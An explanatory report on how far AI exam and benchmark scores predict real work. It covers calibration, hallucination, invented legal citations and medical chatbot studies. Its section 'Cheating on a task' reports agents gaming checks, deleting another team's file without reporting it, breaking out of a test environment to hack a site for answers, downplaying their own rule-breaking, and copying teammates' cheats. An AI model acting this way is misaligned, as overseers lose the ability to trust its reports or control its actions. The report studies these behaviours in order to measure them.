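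A common summary is the root mean square calibration error. The tester squares the gap between average confidence and accuracy for each group, averages the squares weighted by group size, and takes the square root. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the error is √(0.6 × 15² + 0.4 × 0²), or about 12 points.

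A model can have a low calibration error and still fabricate often. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that gets 80% of answers right and states 80% confidence every time is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. For that, the model has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

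Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested both properties by asking models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, which is a concern when a model works unsupervised.

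Models can also be underconfident. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a method for measuring calibration on hard questions. The company also used this method on simple mathematics problems, where OpenAI's o3 answered 96.7% correctly but stated an average confidence of only 84%. A user who checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90% might waste a lot of time on correct ones.

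### Accuracy and fabrication in current models

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, scores wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and another marks the answers. The models being tested can't search the web and are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

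The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which amounts to a penalty of 1 mark. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a main score above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives results for newer models on a revised set of questions. The table includes some results from each version. Several figures are calculated from the published scores, and the last column leaves out partly right answers.

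| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the revised test, but it gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini ranks first on the main score, with 54 to Fable's 46. It scores higher than Fable whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a mark. With a penalty of 9 marks, Gemini would score about 17 and Fable −130. However, Fable might answer fewer questions if its instructions stated the penalty.

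In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from before the revision, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but it also fabricated a lot. Its main score was only 20, so about 37% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its main score is outside the top three, so it got fewer than half the questions right. A model that knows more has fewer chances to fabricate, but accuracy alone doesn't predict how often it will fabricate when it doesn't know the answer.

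The best models of 2026 are nevertheless much better than those of 2025 in both respects. The real improvement is probably larger than the table shows, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Fable's 69% means that when it failed to give a fully correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It doesn't mean that 69% of its answers are false. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of only 26%, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, because it could answer so few questions correctly. The last column matters most to someone who has to use the answers.

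None of these figures gives the rate of fabrication in ordinary use. The questions are difficult by design, web search would help with many of them, and some wrong answers will be mix-ups between real facts rather than fabrications.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam are prompted to give a confidence level with every answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes how they collected the exam's 2,500 questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went to expert reviewers.

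The table combines that paper's results with Scale AI's figures for February 2026, which the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50 |

Calibration error fell by almost half while accuracy rose, but this doesn't prove that the models became better at recognising doubtful answers. A model that always states 95% confidence has a calibration error of 90 when it gets 5% of questions right and 49 when it gets 46% right. The two Gemini models fit this pattern closely, so the lower calibration error of Google's later model may come entirely from its higher accuracy.

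GPT-5's improvement came partly from stating more doubt, not only from higher accuracy. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its calibration error, so GPT-5's confidence averaged at most about 75% (25% accuracy plus a calibration error of 50 points). By a similar calculation, GPT-4o's must have averaged more than 80%. GPT-5 was still far too confident for an exam on which three-quarters of its answers were wrong.

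The way contributors chose the questions makes overconfidence look worse. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in five of its 80%-confidence answers wrong, and a test made only of those failures would make it look very overconfident. This affects older models most, because contributors used models of that generation to select the questions. Mistakes in the answer key add to the problem. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. These subjects make up 18% of the exam, so about 5% of all the answers might be affected.

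Accuracy has risen since February. Scale Labs lists a top score of 60.6% on a revised version of the exam, so the calibration errors of the newest models may be lower.

### Guessing by people

People guess on exams too, and most examiners don't penalise them for it. This matters less to an employer than guessing by a model, because people learn to handle doubt mostly outside exams. A junior doctor who guessed at a drug interaction in an exam can still tell a colleague on the ward that she isn't sure. Unlike a model, she also has a career to lose if she invents a source. Unless someone has tested a model for fabrication, its exam score is no reason to expect it to abstain at work when it is unsure.

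Professionals are often overconfident too, especially on very hard questions, so this advantage is easy to exaggerate. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Meyer, Payne and colleagues asked 118 American doctors to diagnose patients from written descriptions. The doctors got about 55% of the easier cases right and about 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 6.4 out of 10 means 64%, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the harder cases was 58 percentage points, about as large as the calibration errors of many models on Humanity's Last Exam.

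Doctors, however, work in a system that allows for some of them being wrong. Colleagues, laboratory results and later appointments all give them chances to change their minds. Checking a model's answers in the same way would also catch many of its mistakes, but only if reviewers don't treat a confident tone as a reason to skip the check.

### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known failures of that checking have happened in court. Since the first prominent American example in 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed documents citing court decisions that a chatbot made up. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, but the multiple-choice half of the exam can't show whether a model invents cases, because candidates choose from the options given and don't have to cite any.

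The theory about facts that appear only once doesn't explain invented citations well. Real publications usually appear many times in training text, in reference lists and on their authors' websites, yet models often invent fake ones. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same is probably true of court decisions, whose names and numbers also follow a format that is easy to imitate.

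Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By June 2026 it had 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill (2026), a company blog, puts the count at 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

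The total tripled in less than a year, but this doesn't mean models became three times as likely to invent cases. More lawyers may be using AI, opponents and judges may be checking citations more often, and volunteers may be reporting more of what they find. The American share may partly reflect where Charlotin's contributors look.

The count also isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Charlotin includes only filings that led to a court decision, and he says that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and some entries concern false quotations or out-of-date advice rather than invented cases. Above all, the database doesn't count AI-assisted filings that contained no such errors. The 2,184 bad filings would be about one in 460 if there were a million AI-assisted filings in total, but about one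 in 9,000 if there were 20 million.

Controlled tests can measure how often a tool hallucinates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and others, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search a collection of legal documents before answering. These rates apply to the study's own test questions and to products that are now old. They also don't show how many errors would reach a judge, because a careful lawyer would look up each case before filing.

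Checking citations is the lawyer's responsibility, and courts are starting to say so explicitly. UNC Law Library describes a court rule that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers. The people who signed these filings had good reason to check the citations, and many had passed a bar exam.

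## Comparing exam results with results in real work

Before citing a case, a lawyer has to work out which cases might matter, find them, read them and decide when she has searched enough. Exam candidates do very little of this because the examiners have done it for them. Passing an exam therefore shows what a model can do with a problem that somebody else has prepared.

### What an exam question supplies

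Examiners pick out the facts that a doctor needs. An exam question about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema would state his age, how quickly the pain came on and whether he has been ill before. A real patient with the same headache might say only that his head hurts. The suddenness suggests bleeding around the brain, but he may not know that it matters, so somebody has to ask him.

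A multiple-choice exam question has one correct answer, which the examiners chose in advance. On a hospital ward, doctors often have to act before anyone knows the diagnosis, and two good doctors may reasonably order different tests. An exam candidate is also done with a question once she picks an option, while a doctor has to decide when she has enough evidence to stop testing and think again if the treatment doesn't work.

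Exam candidates don't have to deal with other people. A patient who needs hospital care may not want to spend his Friday night there, and a correct diagnosis won't help him unless somebody persuades him to go.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that ready-made questions can hide weaknesses such as settling on a diagnosis too soon, ordering tests indiscriminately and holding on to a first guess. Such questions may also hide strengths, since a model might ask more thorough questions than a busy doctor. Researchers can find out only by having the model, or the person using it, do the work that ready-made questions leave out.

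### Chatbots as medical advisers to the public

The student with the headache comes from one of ten scenarios in a randomized experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, first released in 2025 and later published in *Nature Medicine*. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

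The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each played the patient in one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. They got credit for naming at least one condition on the doctors' list.

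The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of correctly naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, though the control group still succeeded in somewhat under half of its answers. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

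The models alone also did poorly at choosing a course of action. On average, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time but chose the right response only 56% of the time, even when given every fact. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users on this choice was not statistically significant. Better communication would therefore have helped people much more with identifying the condition than with deciding whether to call an ambulance.

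### Where the information was lost

Relevant conditions were lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they received the full scenario, a drop of about 26 percentage points. People then named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points.

Part of the reason is that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user began with only some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 conversations included more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

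People were also bad at choosing from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random. Picking 1.33 of 2.21 suggestions at random would keep any particular one about 60% of the time. That alone would reduce the 69% to about 41%, which accounts for most of the loss after the models had named a relevant condition.

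A doctor who suspects bleeding around the brain would explain to the patient that he needs to go to hospital now, rather than offer it as one of two or three possibilities and leave him to choose. Medical exams can test whether a candidate knows this, but a multiple-choice question can't test whether she would make the patient understand it.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room, which could have led to a patient's death. Tests with reworded questions are meant to catch this kind of inconsistency.

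Professionals don't always do much better with a model's help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists in both cases. In another study they cite, doctors using a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

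The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so the percentages describe chatbots that are now old. A model that asked more questions could get some of the missing information, and one that gave clearer advice might persuade more people to follow it. The participants were also acting, with no real pain to describe, and were paid £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than a frightened patient would. But the same was true of the control group, so this doesn't easily explain why the people with chatbots did worse.

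### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

To see whether an exam could have predicted these results, the researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions described earlier. The models scored higher on these questions than people using the models did in the scenarios. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

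The models' exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results. A model's high score on headache questions, for example, gave little indication of how well people with headaches would do with its help. A hospital therefore could not reliably predict users' results by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 40 points, from the exam score. With only three models and ten scenarios, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation, though not a strong one.

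Many developers test medical chatbots on simulated patients, which are language models following a script. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. A developer who relied on them would have expected much better results than real users got.

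### A system that has to ask for the facts

The strongest evidence in favour of AI in medicine also comes from a simulation, but one that demands much more of the system than an exam does. Microsoft's MAI-DxO directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, the same day as Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

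Nori and colleagues describe the design in an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. Each encounter begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask a question, order a specific test or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file. It reveals a finding only when the system asks for it, and it refuses vague requests.

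In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for errors. The system gives a diagnosis when it is confident enough. A separate language model then scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means the patient's care would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

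According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of a set of difficult cases right. Doctors who could use textbooks and online references got 36%, and doctors without them got 22%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and doctors got 47%.

The emergency cases are the better guide to ordinary practice because the journal's cases are unusually hard, and a general doctor would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Access to references also raised the doctors' scores considerably. In the 2025 version, the doctors averaged 20%, and the system's accuracy was four times as high. With references, the ratio falls to 2.3 on the difficult cases, and it is 1.7 on the typical ones. The system's advantage on the typical cases is still large, since it missed 20%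 of them while the doctors missed 53%.

Most of this ability comes from the underlying models. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 alone got 78.6% of the difficult cases right, at an estimated $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO directing it, o3 got 79.9% right at $2,397 per case, so MAI-DxO mainly saved money. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that stronger base models also account for much of the improvement in the published study, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

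GPT-4o was tested in both this simulation and the experiment with the public. On its own, it got 49.3% of the difficult cases right, more than twice the doctors' 20% in the same version of the study. Yet people who used it to assess everyday symptoms did worse at naming a condition than people who didn't. Newer models therefore can't be the only reason the two studies' results differ. The difference probably has more to do with who supplied the facts and who had to act on the answer.

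### What the simulation leaves out

It is much easier to get information from the gatekeeper than from a patient, because the gatekeeper has the whole file, answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom. In the experiment with the public, missing information was one of the main reasons the models failed to mention the right condition.

The gatekeeper also has to make up some test results, because doctors and models often ordered tests that the original hospital had never done, and the answer "not available" would have shown them that they were on the wrong track. The made-up results are meant to fit the rest of the case, but they could give the answer away because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. Doctors checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. They also marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed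 with the marking model on only five, mostly because its marking was too strict. Using models as gatekeeper and marker is therefore unlikely to explain a lead of more than 30 points.

It is harder to rule out that a model saw the cases in training. The journal published them between 2017 and 2025, and the researchers set aside the 56 most recent ones, partly because many had appeared after the models' training ended. GPT-5.5 is newer than the models in that version of the study and may have seen more of the cases.

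What happens after the diagnosis is more important. EconoTimes points out that the study didn't measure the quality of treatment or whether patients got better, and that it compared the system with individual doctors rather than specialist teams. Every difficult case also had a diagnosis to find, whereas in an emergency department the right decision is sometimes to send someone home without one.

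Other studies have removed some of these limits. A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real cases from the hospital's emergency department. The team graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model matched and often outperformed doctors. This is better evidence than a magazine-style puzzle because the information from a patient's arrival was as incomplete for the model as it had been for the staff. However, the staff had collected that information for the model.

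A test of diagnosis also leaves out the cardiologists, nurses and relatives who shape a patient's care. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time" in The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. He added that a tricky final diagnosis doesn't necessarily reflect how real medicine works, and that the open question is how to use such a model to improve care.

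A model can both diagnose and treat patients, at least in simulations. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had a model manage virtual patients who needed urgent care. The model had to interpret text, sound and images while the patient's condition changed, and it stabilised patients. The researchers compared its decisions with those of an expert emergency doctor and with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students. The study had only four scenarios, so it shows that a model can do this kind of work but not how often it would fail across the range of emergencies that hospitals treat.

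### Job tasks outside medicine

Outside medicine, one recent result looks much worse for AI. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested models on job tasks from more than 50 industries, and the models scored below 25%, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (July 2026). Several stronger models have come out since then.

A model with high exam scores can still produce such a low figure, because occasional errors accumulate over a long job. If a task has 20 independent parts and a model would score 93% on an exam testing each part separately, it would complete the whole task without a mistake only 23% of the time (0.93²⁰ = 0.23).

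How much one mistake lowers a model's score on a work task depends on the marking. All-or-nothing marking is fair if one wrong figure makes a report useless. If a colleague can correct the figure in a minute, partial credit gives a better idea of the time saved.

A low score is also hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Doctors without references got only 22% of Microsoft's difficult cases right, but that doesn't mean they can't do their jobs. To judge whether a model is far behind experienced staff, an employer needs to know how those staff scored on the same tasks, with the same tools and markers.

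### Cheating on a task

All these tests measure whether a model can do the work. A model that can do it may still cheat, for example by changing a check so that faulty work passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models have few chances to do it on multiple-choice exams, so a dishonest model can earn the same score as a conscientious one.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often models cheat when they work as agents, using software to carry out a task instead of just answering a question. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

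In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent achieved the stated goal, so someone who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

Some of the rates in this table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from Gray Swan.

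| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly in the Korean entrance exam test but cheated in about one run in 25 here, which nobody could have predicted from its exam score. Models also differ far more in how often they cheat than in their scores on most exams. Among Google's models alone, the cheating rate ranges from 8% to 63%, so a buyer needs the figure for the exact model.

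Even a low rate of cheating matters when an agent does many tasks. If each task carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.55). At 4.1% per task, it would almost certainly cheat at least once. Ordinary tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, so the rates in real work could be lower.

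Like an error rate, a cheating rate doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few tasks. A model with a rate of 4% may cheat every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or it may cheat occasionally in all of them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also looked for cheating, which it defined as exceeding a task's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. All five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the researchers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it did.

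A model's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again on a different problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any teammate's work.

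A company that tests one agent and then deploys 50 that can read each other's work may see much more cheating than its test suggested. It would need to test the agents together, in a setup like the one it plans to use.

Cheating can also make test scores misleading. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If such an attempt succeeded and nobody noticed, the score would show only that the agents could steal the answers. Cheating of this kind is hardly a concern in an exam where the model sees only the questions and has no tools, but it becomes a concern when the test resembles real work, because the access the model needs for the work also makes cheating possible.

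### Where exam scores are a fair guide

The medical studies differ mainly in who has to find the facts and who has to use the answer:

| Setting | Source of the facts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | The examiner selects them | The answer matches the key |
| Models alone in the study by Bean and colleagues | Doctors write them down | The model names a listed condition or the right action |
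| People with chatbots in the same study | The user decides what to mention | The user names a listed condition or the right action |
| MAI-DxO | The system asks a gatekeeper | The diagnosis matches the published one |
| Hospital care | Staff question and examine the patient | The patient gets suitable treatment and, ideally, recovers |

An exam score is a fair guide to performance in real work when someone competent supplies the facts and can use the answer. The three 2024 chatbots did well on exam questions and also named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of written scenarios. A doctor who types in a complete case and asks for a list of possible diagnoses is setting a similar task. MAI-DxO's results suggest that strong models can also find many of the facts themselves, as long as their questions get clear answers.

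An exam score is a much weaker guide when a patient or customer has to describe the problem and act on the advice. It also doesn't show how well a model judges urgency. The 2024 chatbots did this badly, and OpenAI's consumer health tool still did in the triage test described earlier. Long tasks need to be tested from start to finish because small error rates add up. Exams provide almost no evidence about whether a model will cheat.

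Researchers have linked doctors' exam scores to their patients' survival, but none of these studies of AI measured what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. The company has not given a start date. The study would include patients' own accounts, which the simulation lacks, but comparing assessments wouldn't show whether the patients were better off.

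## How people misjudge a model from its successes and failures

Few people who decide whether to use a model have seen a study of its work. More often, they have read that it passed an exam or watched it answer a few questions. They then guess how it will do on other work, using a rule that works well for judging people but often works poorly for AI.

### One scale for ability and difficulty

Suppose a mathematics teacher has a new pupil and thinks it equally likely that the pupil is strong or weak. In terms of the Rasch formula, let a strong pupil have an ability of 1 and a weak one an ability of −1. On an easy item (difficulty −1), a strong pupil has an 88% chance and a weak one 50%. On a hard item (difficulty 1), the chances are 50% and 12%. After seeing one answer, the teacher should think:

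| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Hard item right | 81% |
| Easy item right | 64% |
| Hard item wrong | 36% |
| Easy item wrong | 19% |

A success on a hard item is strong evidence of high ability, and a failure on an easy item is strong evidence of low ability. A success on an easy item or a failure on a hard one changes a teacher's mind much less.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same rule to AI. They call this human projection, which means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI model. They write it as

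perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 0 knows what the AI finds hard. Someone with a λ of 1 judges it entirely by what people find hard.

### Predictions about ChatGPT's mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed an AI whose successes depended little on how hard people find a problem. They ran the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online got about 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.04 between human difficulty and ChatGPT's failures, compared with 0.40 in the Spanish health exams.

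The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of the problems each and to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them, with a bonus for accurate estimates. The average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right, but participants were wrong about which problems ChatGPT would miss. They expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and only about 65% of the hardest.

Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and theirs fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. People may project only partly onto AI, or participants may have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at mathematics. Estimates from the tenth of this group with the most faith in human test takers support the second explanation, since they fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

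In the last part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. Seeing it solve one of the hardest problems raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail one of the easiest lowered them by about 5 points more than seeing it fail one of the hardest, though neither difference was justified for ChatGPT.

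ChatGPT 3.5 is very old and its results are no guide to current models, but the finding is about the people who judged it. Their guesses might even be more accurate for a newer model, since the models in the Spanish exams did much worse on the questions people found hardest than on the easiest ones. The harm from projection therefore depends on how closely the questions a model gets wrong match the ones people find hard.

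Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection may be rational. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so how well a person would do is a natural first guess at how well the AI will do. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for people and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the error but might take much longer to find out what the AI is good for.

### Handing over everything or nothing

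Someone who projects completely assumes that people and AI differ only in ability, on a single scale. Evidence that an AI beats people at one kind of task therefore convinces that person that it beats people at every kind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person will never settle on using AI for some tasks and people for others, even when that would be best.

They tried this out with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between the AI and a randomly chosen person, and after each one they saw whether their pick had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems from each set. The success rates imply these results:

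| Who solves the problems | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People the easy ones, the AI the hard ones | 14.4 |
| The AI all of them | 13.2 |
| People all of them | 10.1 |
| The AI the easy ones, people the hard ones | 8.9 |

One group of 59 participants saw an AI named Morgan, with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw the same AI presented as a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% in the black box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to choose the best arrangement (55%, compared with 73%).

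These groups are small. An earlier sample of 309 people also handed everything to the black box less often, but did not choose the best arrangement more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which problems were hard for people, and so labelled the problems by school level the second time. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which explains part of the difference but apparently not all.

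More than half of Morgan's group still found the best arrangement, although people who project completely should not find it. Evidently, most people can learn where an AI is weak if they see enough results and can tell the tasks apart. Morgan's group had unusually good conditions for learning, since they made 60 quick choices and were told the truth after each one. A manager who hears about a model's mistakes months later, if at all, has much less information to learn from.

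### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of prepared ones and returns the stored answer to the closest match. Staff have checked the stored answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice that answers a different question.

One parent, for example, asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers collected five pairs of real conversations like this. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally unhelpful, but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

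They then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the strange ones. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more, and trust by 75% more, among those who saw the strange mistakes. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of articles, 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

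Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, because Dewey is usually helpful and does not judge similarity as people do. This is debatable, since a parent might reasonably suspect that a system that confuses car seats with baby food matches questions less well than one that confuses two questions about car seats. The experiment also suggests that the milder reaction is risky, because the answers that reduced trust in Dewey less were just as useless, and in ordinary use a parent is more likely to overlook a plausible mistake than an absurd one.

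### Guessing from one question to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from a model's answers. The study used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The size of the revision shows how far the participant generalised from one question to the other.

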